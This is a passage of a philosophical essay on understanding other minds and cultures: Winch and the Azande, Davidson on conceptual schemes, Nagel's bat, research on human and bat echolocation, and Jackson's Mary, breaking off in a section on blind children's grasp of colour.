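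Winch replied that in that case the European is the one making the mistake, because he treats Zande thought as a theory and so presses it towards a contradiction where it would not naturally go. The Azande want to know who is harming them this month, and they don't need to work out who all the witches are to do that. This seems right, and we do the same. Most of us hold that a human life is beyond price and also accept speed limits that we know will lead to deaths. A visitor who concluded that this refuted our morality would have misunderstood how we use the phrase "beyond price".

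The defence works less well for the oracle. When both fowls die, the Azande themselves object to the contradiction, and they throw out the verdict and sometimes the poison. Winch compares Zande crop rites with Christian prayer. He thinks the rites let people acknowledge that their lives depend on things they can't control, and that it is misleading to see them only as bad ways of controlling those things. Lerner complains that philosophers of religion have been unable to recognise secular people in traditional societies, and the oracle partly supports his complaint. A man who asks *benge* whether a journey will be safe wants to know whether it will be safe. If so, accuracy is one of the practice's own standards, and an outsider who suspects that the birds die at random is criticising the oracle by a standard its users accept.

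### Standards that everyone shares

As Sharrock notes, Winch's discussion of the Azande is part of a reply to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre held that we can't help using our own standards of rationality when we study other people, because to call a practice intelligible is already to judge that it makes sense. He thought some practices don't make sense, and his example was a report about Aboriginal Australian men who each carried a stick or stone and treated it as their own soul. If a man lost his stick, he anointed himself as people anoint the dead.

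Winch asked his readers to think of a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair. If he loses it, he may feel guilty and even ask her to forgive him. The comparison makes the Aboriginal man easier to follow because we can imagine reacting that way ourselves, but it helps less with interpreting him. We know roughly what a lover means when he says he carries her heart with him, and we know he would deny that it has literally left her body, but we don't know what the Aboriginal man would deny in the same way.

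Mounce has a similar example but draws a different conclusion from it. Someone who is asked to jab a pin into the eyes in a picture of his mother will hesitate. If he does it and she then develops an eye disease, he may feel for a moment that he caused it. The reaction is natural and nearly anyone can understand it, but the belief that goes with it is absurd. So even if Winch is right that we have misjudged how strange magic is, the Azande could still be wrong about witches.

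Steven Lukes stated the case for shared standards more exactly in "Some Problems about Rationality" (1967). He argued that any people who use a language to state beliefs must distinguish truth from falsehood, or a visitor could never find out which objects their words stand for. They must also have something that works as "not", and must treat asserting a thing and denying it as incompatible, or nothing they said would amount to a belief. Lukes allowed that many other standards vary between societies, such as what counts as a good reason for suspecting a neighbour. But he thought that without the common ones we could not even tell that the people were speaking.

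The poison oracle supports his view. Azande reverse the question for the second fowl and reject the result when both birds die. They could do neither unless they saw that the neighbour can't be both guilty and innocent. They differ from the sceptic only afterwards, when they look for a broken taboo instead of giving up on the oracle as he does.

Winch had already conceded most of this. He wrote that to say a society has a language is also to say that it has a concept of rationality. But he thought that requiring consistency doesn't settle what counts as consistent in a particular practice, and he wanted to say more about what we have in common with the people we study. According to *Synopsis of Winch*, he held that we have no category much like Zande magic, and that we must make room for one instead of sorting what Azande do into science and non-science. To do so, we have to relate their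 rules to what he calls different possibilities of making sense of human life. He argued that every society must make something of birth, death and sexual relations, which he called "limiting notions". He took the idea partly from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who observed that all peoples have some religion, marry solemnly and bury their dead.

This answers readers who think that Winch confined each society to its own standards. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, stress that he thought practices such as science or witch-hunting have meaning only through their connections with a wider human life. An outsider who knows that people everywhere have to do something about their dead can recognise a funeral before understanding a word of it. Lions are also born, mate and die, but Winch's notions help only with creatures that have some conception of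 these events, and he thought that having one set people apart from animals. The notions also don't address the dispute over truth, since two peoples might understand each other's funerals perfectly and still disagree about whether poisoning a fowl can reveal adultery.

### Knowing Chinese by numbers

Winch had already argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that statistics could not settle a disagreement like his later dispute with Evans-Pritchard. The German sociologist Max Weber had proposed checking an interpretation of what people are doing against statistics about what they actually do. Winch replied that statistics may give us reason to doubt an interpretation, but that we then need a better interpretation. If someone takes a tribe's magic for failed science, he argued, statistics about what its members are likely to do on various occasions will not correct the mistake.

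Winch compares this with knowing a language. He says that a firm grasp of how probable the various Chinese words are doesn't amount to understanding Chinese, since a person could have it without knowing that he was dealing with a language at all. A clerk could count the marks in a pile of Chinese newspapers, find that the most common one makes up about one mark in twenty-five, and correctly predict its share of the next day's edition, all without knowing that the marks were writing. He still couldn't interpret a line of the papers, because for Winch that means grasping the point or meaning of what somebody says or does.

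The example shows that one kind of prediction can succeed without any interpretation. Winch argued, however, that to predict what someone will decide, we usually have to know the concepts that person uses to think about the choice. A forecaster who doesn't know what a mortgage is will do badly at predicting who will take one out.

The example's scope is less clear, because word frequencies are such poor statistics. Suppose the clerk instead listened to people and recorded which remarks followed which and what was happening at the time. He notices that when someone by the window makes a certain sound, the others nearly always fetch umbrellas. Wittgenstein required this kind of regular connection between sounds and actions before he would call something a language, and field linguists rely on it when they start from nothing. Winch could reply that the clerk is already interpreting when he describes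 the people as fetching umbrellas. Perhaps, but then the right statistics can be part of how someone comes to interpret. Language models learn from far richer statistics than word frequencies, though mostly without a record of the accompanying actions, so we cannot tell from Winch's sentence about Chinese whether they understand anything.

### People who sell wood by the area

In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines people who pile timber to whatever height they like and sell it at a price proportional to the area it covers. They justify this by saying that of course someone who buys more timber must pay more. A visitor could predict their behaviour after one morning at their market.

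Suppose a merchant charges ten pence for each square metre of ground his logs cover, and he has twelve cubic metres of logs. Stacked four metres high, they cover three square metres and cost 30 pence. Spread half a metre deep, they cover twenty-four square metres and cost 240 pence. A visitor could buy the tall stack, spread out the logs and sell them for eight times what he paid.

Wittgenstein wonders how he could show these people that a pile covering more ground doesn't really contain more wood. He might take a pile they consider small and spread out the logs until it becomes a "big" one. This might convince them. But they might also say that now it is a lot of wood and costs more, and that would be the end of the matter. He writes that we should presumably conclude that they don't mean the same thing by "a lot of wood" as we do, and that they have a quite different system of payment.

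We can predict what the wood-sellers will charge, since the price is ten times the area. If "more wood" in their language just means "wood covering more ground", we can also interpret what they say, and it is true but trivial. But then we don't understand why they charge by area. If a merchant told us he was charging for space in his yard, his prices would make sense, because we pay for parking in much the same way. The wood-sellers give no such reason and talk instead about how much timber the customer gets.

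In *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Riegelnik discusses Barry Stroud's influential reading, on which these people seem comprehensible at first but become less so as we imagine more of their lives. Stroud asks us to imagine turning a plank from its broad side onto its edge. It then covers less ground, so by their reckoning there should be less wood. A man might lift as much wood as he can, drop it, and find from the way it scattered that he had lifted more than he can lift. One house might be twice the size of another built to the same plan and contain less wood. We could add that the twelve cubic metres, as we measure them, burn for the same number of evenings whether their owner paid 30 pence or 240, and that people who rely on the fire for warmth ought eventually to notice this.

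If they do notice, and start buying only tall stacks, they are people like us with a foolish way of setting prices. If they never notice, we have to alter so much else about them, including what they want wood for, that it is no longer clear what we are imagining. Stroud took Wittgenstein to hold a position between two views of counting and measuring. One, which Riegelnik associates with the logician Gottlob Frege, is that anyone who reckons differently from us must be insane. The other is that people could simply have agreed on different rules. The example partly supports Stroud's middle position, because we can describe a way of measuring that isn't ours but understand it only as far as we can connect it with the rest of a life. It doesn't rule out that further details could make these people intelligible.

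### Davidson on untranslatable languages

An interpreter of the wood-sellers can say either that they mean what we mean by "more wood" and have a false belief about it, or that they believe what we believe and use the words differently. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, describes the same choice in an ordinary case. A companion watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" a little differently than we do. In either case, we can work out what he means only because we assume that he is right about nearly everything else, such as that there is a boat.

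Davidson thinks that all interpretation works like this. We can't find out what a stranger's words mean unless we know a good deal about what he believes, and we can't find out in any detail what he believes until we know what his words mean. So we have to start by assuming that he agrees with us about most things. We note which sentences he accepts as true and in what circumstances, and match them with sentences that we take to be true then. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, but Davidson denies that it is generous or even optional. He argues that there are no mistakes to find until we have matched sentences in this way.

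Davidson uses this against the idea that different peoples see the world through different "conceptual schemes", or systems of concepts, some of which may have no equivalent in ours. He identifies a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so people with a wholly different scheme would have to speak a language that we could not translate at all. He believes that no such language is possible, but he wants to argue for this conclusion. Many readers take his argument to be that any evidence that we couldn't interpret an activity in our language would equally be evidence that it wasn't speech. He calls that argument unsatisfactory as it stands, because it makes being translatable part of the definition of a language by fiat.

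Speaking requires beliefs and intentions as finely divided as sentences. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents himself as believing exactly that, and it is hard to see how we could credit him with such a specific belief without translating what he said. Davidson also considers getting round the problem in stages, where we translate Saturnian into English and a Saturnian translates Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody can translate Plutonian into English. But we have only the Saturnian's word, in our own translation, that he is translating. If his translations came out as nonsense in English, we would start to doubt our own translation of Saturnian.

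In his main argument, Davidson asks what else could make something a language if we can't appeal to translation. People say that a conceptual scheme organises the world, or that it fits experience. Davidson replies that one can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things, and in ways we can recognise. He thinks that fitting all possible experience just means being true. A different scheme would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but that we can't translate. Davidson then draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white," in which the second half translates the quoted sentence. Davidson concludes that we can't understand truth, as applied to a language,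 apart from translation into one we know.

This last step is doubtful. A boy may say that everything in his sister's physics textbook is true. He knows what he is claiming, and he may well be right, although he couldn't translate a page of it into words he understands. Davidson could answer that somebody can translate it, even if the boy can't.

The part about charity is stronger. It gives us good reason to think we could never establish from evidence both that some people had a language and that we could translate none of it. Similarly, researchers who study sperm whale calls can't be sure the whales have a language until they can say what some of the calls mean. Davidson does not claim to have shown that every speaker shares one scheme. He writes that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either.

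Davidson's argument does not remove Winch's problem. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he infers that there are no alternative schemes from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages. The Zande case suggests how a translatable language might still express an alternative scheme. Evans-Pritchard could translate everything a questioner said to the poison, but Winch's point was that a reader could have the whole translation and still mistake the rite for a failed experiment.

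### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel thought Davidson's view made the world depend on human minds. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he attacks the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He considers this a form of idealism and quotes Davidson's remark about truth and translation as an example.

Nagel replies by imagining people who never pass a mental age of nine. They speak a language and know a great deal, but no amount of teaching could make them understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields. Ordinary nine-year-olds, by contrast, may only need more time. If no other kind of human being had ever existed, a philosopher among these people might use Davidson's argument to conclude that no truth could be beyond their powers of expression. He would be wrong, since the equations would still hold. Nagel suggests that we might be in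 the same position relative to cleverer beings, permanently unable to understand some truths.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel never discusses Davidson's reasons, in particular the appeal to Tarski. He also offers Davidson a reply. A child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show him on the board. The child can't understand, and tests reveal that he never will, except in the simplest positions. Yet he has all the concepts the explanation uses, since he knows what a king and a move are. So a language can express truths that some of its speakers can't grasp. Davidson could therefore accept that some truths are forever beyond us while insisting that all of them can be expressed in English.

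It is less obvious that this works for Maxwell's equations, which use notions that Nagel's people don't have, such as a field and a rate of change. Perhaps a patient physicist could define each notion in simpler words, and those words in simpler ones, until the equations became a statement hundreds of pages long using only terms that a nine-year-old knows. Even if that could be done, the statement would be no use to its readers. If Edward's defence succeeds, it does so by separating translating from understanding, so that a sentence can count as translated into people's language even though none of them can tell what it means.

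Nagel's people could also have excellent evidence that the physicists are talking to each other. They understand the physicists when they ask for the salt or complain about the rain. They see one physicist read out something incomprehensible over the telephone and another, a hundred miles away, build a radio that works. That is evidence of speech that they can't interpret, so the one-sentence argument that Davidson found unsatisfactory fails for parts of a language. This would hardly surprise Davidson, who says that we can make sense of a local failure of translation against a background of success. But he doesn't allow for the possibility that a local failure might be permanent and cover most of what the other side knows. A being far cleverer than we are might discuss the weather with us intelligibly, and we couldn't tell how much of the rest of its conversation we were missing.

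## Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that humans trying to understand the experience of some other animals are in much the same position as the people he imagined twelve years later, who could never learn Maxwell's equations. He took his example from his country house in Pennsylvania. In the preface to an anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) recalls that bats nested in the woodwork and that one occasionally got lost and ended up indoors. He was alarmed, and he supposes the bat was too.

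Before Nagel, the philosopher B. A. Farrell had asked in 1950 what it would be like to be a bat, and Timothy Sprigge had proposed in 1971 that a creature is conscious only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Nagel says he had forgotten Farrell's paper and hadn't read Sprigge's.

Most bats perceive their surroundings mainly by sonar, or echolocation. A bat makes rapid, very high-pitched calls, and its brain compares them with their echoes. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so the echo from a moth 1.7 metres away arrives roughly ten milliseconds after the call, and the bat can judge the distance from the delay. Nagel adds that bats can make out size, shape, motion and texture this way, with a precision comparable to human sight.

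### The argument in steps

1. If an animal has conscious experience, there is something it is like to be that animal. Nagel calls this the subjective character of its experience.
2. Bats have experience. Much of it comes through sonar, which doesn't work like any human sense, so we have no reason to suppose that it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.
3. Our own experience provides the material for our imagination.
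4. We can't reach the bat's experience by adding to our own, by taking parts of it away, or by modifying what is left.
5. So we can form only a schematic conception of what it is like to be a bat.

A schematic conception of an experience covers its general type but not its specific character. We can say that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. Similarly, a dinner guest who is told that the soup will be sour knows the general kind of taste to expect without knowing exactly how the soup will taste.

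Nagel argues that imagining ourselves living as bats does not tell us what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Someone might imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in her mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic. If she succeeds, she has imagined only what it would be like for her, with her human mind, to behave as a bat does. It would not help if she could gradually turn into a bat, because nothing in her present make-up lets her imagine what the later stages would feel like.

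The fourth step needs more support than Nagel gives it, since people can sometimes imagine an experience they have never had. David Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade by noticing the gap between its neighbours. Nagel must hold that sonar is much further from human experience than the missing shade is from the other blues. His reason is in the second step, so the argument depends on how different sonar is from anything people do.

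### Points of view

A point of view, as Nagel uses the term, is a type that many individuals can share, and people can often take up one that isn't their own. A woman who has had toothache can say correctly what her brother's toothache is like. Nagel requires only that she be similar enough to her brother to understand the description in the first person as well as in the third. Some readers take Nagel to be saying that each person's experience is private to that person, but he denies this.

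Similarity comes in degrees, and Nagel does not place the limit of understanding at the boundary of the human species. He says that he cannot access the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably cannot access his. He also allows, in note 8, that people may be able to take up the point of view of a very different animal roughly or partially, in which case their conception of its experience will also be rough or partial.

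In the same note, Nagel says his point is not that we cannot *know* what it is like to be a bat. But an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* reports him as disputing our capacity to know it, and he writes in the 2024 preface that there was something about the bat's experience that we "didn't and couldn't know". Nagel's two statements are compatible, because nobody can know a fact they can't conceive of. An astronomer who doesn't know whether a distant planet has life understands the question but lacks the evidence. Nagel claims that with the bat we can't even understand what the answer would be.

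But Nagel's argument may support the claim about knowledge better than the one about conception. Suppose sonar happens to feel much like sight. Then a person who pictures a pale moth against a dark sky has formed a fair conception of the bat's experience and lacks only a reason to think so. The second step is only that we have no reason to expect a resemblance, so it doesn't rule this out.

Nagel answers readers who doubt that there can be facts we can't conceive of by imagining Martians, his term for any intelligent beings totally different from us. Suppose some Martians study us and can credit us only with general types of mental state, such as perception and appetite. They might conclude that there is nothing more precise that it is like to be human. We know that they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us, and Nagel thinks we would make the same mistake if we concluded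 this about bats. The reply works against anyone who says that whatever we can't describe doesn't exist, but it doesn't show how much the Martians would miss. If they worked out in detail which colours people confuse and which pains people find worse, they would know a good deal more about us than that we have perception and appetite.

Nagel meant this as a step in an argument about physicalism, the view that mental processes are physical processes. Scientists explain lightning by setting aside how it looks to us and describing it in terms that a Martian without eyes could understand. Nagel argues that if they set aside how an experience feels to its subject, they set aside what they wanted to explain. He concludes that we don't yet understand how physicalism could be true, but says it would be a mistake to infer that it is false. *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism* (Sundström, 2002) shows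 that the point about bats is not enough to support this argument. Nagel thinks science can explain lightning even though Martians could never understand how it looks to us, so he also needs the premise that how an experience feels is essential to it. Someone can therefore accept what Nagel says about imagining bats and remain a physicalist.

### Describing an experience to those who can't have it

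Nagel ended the essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a set of new concepts for describing at least part of what an experience is like to a creature that cannot have it. At present, he wrote, we can think about the subjective character of an experience only by imagining ourselves having it. We would need the new concepts to describe the experience of bats, but he suggested starting with people, by trying to explain to someone blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use. The structure of perception might be easier to describe objectively, he thought, though he expected the explanation to reach a limit eventually.

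A sighted person might explain, for example, that near things hide what is behind them, and that a man walking away takes up less and less of the view without seeming to shrink. A similar account of sonar might begin by saying that the bat gets its information in separate glimpses, one for each call, and that the glimpses come faster as it closes in on a moth. In *Low Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell draws nearly the same line as Nagel between what we can and can't understand. She thinks we can't hope to grasp the quality of alien experiences, but we can learn much more about the forms their structure might take, and that structure is part of what makes experiences feel as they do.

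Fifty years later, Nagel believed that biologists had made progress on this. Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered echolocation in bats, had talked with him at length about animal consciousness in 1973 and 1974, and afterwards campaigned for scientists to study it. In 2024 Carolyn Ristau described in *Animal Sentience* how much Griffin and others had learned about the experiences of bats and other animals. Nagel replied that she had seriously misrepresented him, since he had never thought a bat's experience wholly unknowable. He said that these results were just what he had in mind when he proposed an objective phenomenology, although biological differences still limit what we can know.

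Researchers can draw two kinds of conclusion about an animal's experience from what its senses do. First, they can rule out what the animal can't detect. Monkeys don't detect infrared light, so it isn't part of whatever they see. Second, they can infer differences in experience from what the animal can tell apart. If it can distinguish red from green, the two presumably look different to it. In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, Allen-Hermanson takes both kinds of conclusion from the philosopher Kathleen Akins and regards them as much the same thing as objective phenomenology.

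The second kind of conclusion is less secure. Some people with brain damage deny that they see anything in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess, they say with remarkable accuracy where a light is or which way something is moving. Sundström cites this condition, blindsight, as a case of perceiving something when there is nothing it is like to perceive it. An observer who judged by what these patients can tell apart would credit them with visual experience that they say they don't have. The observer can correct the mistake by asking the patients, but can't ask a bat.

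Sundström also suggests how a physicalist might describe bat experience completely. He argues that what an experience is *of* plausibly determines what it is like. Seeing a certain green differs from seeing a certain yellow because the colours differ, and it is hard to see how else the two experiences could differ. If so, we could find out everything a bat's experiences represent, and we would then have all the material there is for understanding what they are like. We still couldn't put ourselves into the bat's state of mind, but he compares this to running like a leopard, which we can describe exactly without being able to do.

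This doesn't settle whether the person with the description understands the experience. A recipe more or less determines how a dish tastes, but somebody can know the recipe by heart and have no idea of the taste. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any, raises the same doubt about sight. The leopard is a poor comparison here, since nobody thinks we have to run like a leopard to understand how it runs, whereas it is disputed whether a description is enough to understand an experience.

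### People who use echoes

Nagel mentions in his eighth note that blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he suggests that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what it is like to have the bat's more refined sonar. Sighted people may have the ability too. In *Human Echolocation*, Schwitzgebel and Gordon ask readers to hold the book up, read a sentence aloud and notice whether they can hear where the book is. If they can, Nagel overstated his second step, because people do have a sense that works somewhat like sonar.

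But people can be wrong about what this sense is like. Many blind people who could detect a wall before touching it used to believe they felt it on their face, and psychologists called the ability "facial vision". In *Facial Vision*, Supa, Cotzin and Dallenbach (1944) had two blind people and two blindfolded sighted people walk towards an obstacle and report when they noticed it. They could still do it with their faces covered, but when their ears were plugged they walked into the obstacle. Perhaps the blind participants misdescribed an experience of hearing, or perhaps the echoes produced a feeling that seemed to be on the face. Either way, someone who extrapolated from their reports to bats would have concluded that bats have a delicate sense of pressure on the face.

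Norman and colleagues (2021, *Human click-based echolocation*) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people to echolocate by clicking, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. Both groups got better at judging objects and finding their way. So in a few months, a sighted person can take the first step Nagel describes.

It is less clear that she would then share an expert's experience. In *Neural correlates of natural human echolocation in early and late blind echolocation experts*, Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011) scanned the brains of two blind men while they listened to recordings of clicks and echoes. Compared with the same sounds without the echoes, the recordings produced extra activity in a region that processes vision in sighted people. Two sighted men who heard the recordings showed no such activity. The scans show where the experts' brains handle echoes, but we can't infer from this that echolocating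 feels like seeing to the experts.

The second step, from people to bats, is also much larger. Human clicks have most of their energy at a few thousand vibrations per second, and at 3,000 the sound waves are about 11 centimetres long, too long to return much of an echo from a moth. A bat calling at 50,000 vibrations per second produces waves about 7 millimetres long. It may also call well over a hundred times a second just before it catches its prey, whereas a person clicks a few times a second. A trained listener might try to imagine a faster and finer version of what she hears. Her conception of sonar would be richer than Nagel's, but she couldn't tell at what point between human and bat sonar it stopped being accurate.

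### Does the bat have a point of view?

Nagel assumed that bats have experience because they are mammals. Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, used research on the bat's brain to question this. According to Allen-Hermanson, she begins by rejecting the idea that a bat's sonar gives it something like the three-dimensional picture we get from sight, a view he associates with the biologist Richard Dawkins. She thinks bats probably don't represent objects at all, and so may have no point of view.

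To explain why, Akins imagines a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", who flies the bat from a control panel in its head. The dials show how far away a target is, in which direction, how fast the bat is going and whether the target is worth eating. Each instrument corresponds to a region of the bat's auditory cortex. Akins then argues that the pilot has nothing to do, because simple mechanisms can respond to the readings directly. For example, one could trigger a sharp upward turn when a reading shows something large looming ahead. A collection of such mechanisms would explain the rapid, stereotyped movements of many bats, so we needn't suppose that the bat also has a unified picture of trees, insects and other bats. She considers this a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, but not a conclusive one.

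Allen-Hermanson replies that the evidence, taken as a whole, shows bats to be more than automatons driven by reflexes and short loops from input to output. Later experiments support him. A bat searching for food may call about ten times a second, and an insect flying at three metres a second covers 30 centimetres between calls. A bat that only turned towards the latest echo would always aim at where the insect had been. Salles, Diebold and Moss (2020), in *Echolocating bats accumulate information from acoustic snapshots to predict auditory object motion*, tested whether big brown bats track this way or predict the target's motion. They moved a target across in front of a bat, recorded where it aimed its head and how often it called, and compared the results with mathematical models of tracking with and without prediction. The bats anticipated where the target would be, and they kept following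 its path when it passed behind a barrier.

Bats also seem to know their way around a landscape by its echoes. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), Goldshtein and colleagues moved 76 wild Kuhl's pipistrelles to places within about three kilometres of their roosts and tracked them as they flew home. The researchers interfered with the bats' sight, smell and magnetic sense to find out which senses they relied on. They concluded that the bats could work out where they were and navigate for several kilometres by echolocation alone, although the bats did better when they could also see. Sonar has a short range, so a bat navigating this way has to relate the echoes it hears now to places it can't yet detect.

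Both findings count against Akins's picture of a panel of dials wired to the wings. They don't establish that bats are conscious, because a radar system can estimate the course of an aircraft hidden behind a hill, and nobody supposes there is something it is like to be a radar system.

Akins's conclusion would also be weaker than it sounds even if her account of the bat's brain were correct. She uses "point of view" to mean representing a world of particular objects, whereas Nagel means only that there is something it is like to be the animal. An animal could have a point of view in Nagel's sense without having one in hers. Sundström points out that there is something it is like to see nothing but a blue expanse, and a thirsty person's thirst needn't represent any object. If bats get no picture of objects from sonar, then Nagel was wrong to describe sonar as three-dimensional forward perception,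 and we should correct our schematic conception of bat experience. We would then have learned something about what it might be like to be a bat, which is the kind of discovery an objective phenomenology is supposed to provide.

Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, took Akins's work to suggest that there may be nothing it is like to be a bat. His more general objection, in *Consciousness Explained*, doesn't depend on that claim. He argued that we can find out a great deal about what it is like to be a bat from the structure of its perception and behaviour, and that Nagel gave no good reason to believe that anything interesting or theoretically important would be left over. Nagel now agrees with the first point. On the second, he could say that the Martians might find our experience theoretically unimportant and still be missing something about us. But Dennett can fairly ask what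 the missing part would explain, since it seems to add nothing to an account of what bats will do.

### Hacker on "what it is like"

In *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* (2002), Peter Hacker argues that Nagel's question is confused. In ordinary English, he says, we ask what it is like to do something to learn how a person feels about it. Someone who has recovered his sight may tell us that it is wonderful to see again, or very strange. His answer doesn't use the word "like", because he isn't comparing seeing with anything. Hacker thinks that philosophers who say there is "something it is like" to see have mixed this question with a statement of resemblance, and that the result is ungrammatical. He also argues that most experiences don't provoke any feeling. A man walking down the street sees a lamp post and then a postbox, and these are different experiences because they have different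 objects. He would be puzzled if we asked how each of them felt.

Hacker also objects to asking what it is like *for a bat* to be a bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, because men can be soldiers too and she might have been something else. Only a bat can be a bat, and it can't be anything else, so the words "for a bat" add nothing. He thinks the question can at most mean what a bat's life is like, with its pleasures and fears. He says someone who knows a lot about how bats live can answer that without being a bat or resembling one.

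Hacker's objection to the wording may be correct, but Nagel can ask much the same thing in words that Hacker permits. "What is it like to find your way by echoes?" has the same form as "What is it like to see again?", and it allows the contrasts that Hacker demands, since bats, dolphins and some people do it and an adult can learn to. Hacker would still expect an answer about feelings. Suppose that a woman says, after ten weeks of training, that it was eerie at first and is now rather dull. Her husband, who can't do it, understands this answer perfectly, yet she seems to have learned something about hearing a doorway that he hasn't.

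Hacker could say that she has gained a power to perceive doorways by ear, and that there is no further fact about a hidden quality that her husband is missing. He supports this with Wittgenstein's remark that "I see red *thus*" makes sense only if the speaker can point to a sample. But samples help only those who can perceive them. Engineers can slow down a recording of a bat's call until people can hear it, but this only gives us a sample of how the call sounds to us. Even if Hacker is right that no inner quality escapes us, an expert on the lives of bats still lacks something that every bat has. Perhaps we should call it an ability rather than knowledge, but the expert can't gain it by reading more about bats.

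### Predicting bats

Someone can predict a bat's behaviour very accurately without knowing what it is like to be one. Greater horseshoe bats call at a nearly constant pitch of about 83,000 vibrations per second, and their inner ears are extremely sensitive to a narrow band around that pitch. When a bat flies towards something, its motion raises the echo's pitch, just as a siren sounds higher when it approaches. If *v* is the bat's speed and *c* is the speed of sound, the echo from a stationary object has the pitch of the call multiplied by (*c* + *v*)/(*c* − *v*). At five metres a second, a call of 83,000 returns at about 85,500, outside the band where the bat hears best. So a physicist who knew about the ear could predict that a bat flying at that speed will lower its call to about 80,600, which brings the echo back to 83,000. The zoologist Hans-Ulrich Schnitzler reported in 1968 that flying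 horseshoe bats do lower their calls in this way.

The physicist doesn't need to know what an echo sounds like to the bat, or whether it sounds like anything. By contrast, a person who tried to predict the bat's behavior by imagining herself flying in the dark would probably never think of changing the pitch of her voice. Nagel's argument limits prediction by simulation, which depends on having the right material in one's own mind, but it doesn't limit prediction by theory. Nagel himself says that human scientists face no comparable obstacle in learning about the bat's nervous system, and that Martians might come to know more about our brains than we ever will. The same Martians could presumably predict what we will do, including which of us will write about what it is like to see red.

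Nagel complicates this a little in the 2024 book, where he guesses that an experience such as thirst and its accompanying brain state are two aspects of a single thing, for which we have no concept yet. He admits that we would have reason to believe this only if consciousness, or something more basic that entails it, turned out to be essential to explaining behaviour. In that case, a purely physical theory of an animal would leave out part of why it acts. But we can often predict things we can't explain. People predicted eclipses for centuries before they could explain them, and a zoologist who has recorded when bats drink can predict their next visit to a pond without knowing what their thirst is like.

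## What people blind from birth know about colour and sight

In a story the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982, a scientist called Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen colours. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains, including what goes on in people's heads when they look at ripe tomatoes and call them red. She knows as much about human colour vision as a zoologist could ever hope to know about bats. Then someone lets her out and she sees a tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, but philosophers still argue about where the reasoning goes wrong.

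### What Mary gains

The philosopher David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something when she sees the tomato but denied that it is a fact. In "What Experience Teaches" (1988), he developed Laurence Nemirow's suggestion that knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities. Mary can now recognise red things by looking, remember how they look, and imagine the colour when nothing red is in view. This would explain why her books couldn't teach her what seeing red is like. People rarely learn to whistle by reading about it either, and nobody takes this as evidence of non-physical facts about whistling.

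One difficulty is that people sometimes seem to know what an experience is like without having the abilities. A man in a paint shop looks at one card among forty slightly different reds and, while he looks, knows exactly how that shade appears to him. Five minutes later he can't pick it out from its neighbours or call it to mind. Lewis could say that the man had the abilities while he was looking, but then the man seems to have had them because he knew how the shade looked.

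Jackson and Lewis agree that Mary, while in her room, can predict and interpret what people say about red but doesn't know what seeing it is like. That point matters most for understanding other minds, but Daniel Dennett denied that she would lack this knowledge. In *Consciousness Explained*, he imagined her captors testing her with a bright blue banana. She spots the trick at once because she knows how her brain should respond to yellow and notices that it is responding differently. Dennett thought we find her ignorance obvious only because we picture someone who knows a lot about colour, not everything. This is a fair objection to the intuition, but Mary could work out from her own reactions that the banana is blue and still be finding out how blue looks.

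Mary is imaginary, but psychologists can test people who have been blind since birth. They are an imperfect counterpart to her because most of them have seen at most a little light, while Mary can see shapes and shades of grey. They also know about vision only what they have picked up from conversation and reading, whereas she knows the complete science. But blind and sighted people share a language and usually a household, unlike humans and bats, so it is easier to see what difference the missing sense makes.

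John Locke held that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone told that marigolds are yellow might call them yellow but think the word referred to their texture.

### Looking, peeking and sparkling

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who already understood more about colour than Locke's blind man. She knew that people perceive colours only with their eyes, and that physical things have colours but thoughts don't. When an adult told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands. For her, "look" meant exploring by touch, but she understood that sighted people look with their eyes.

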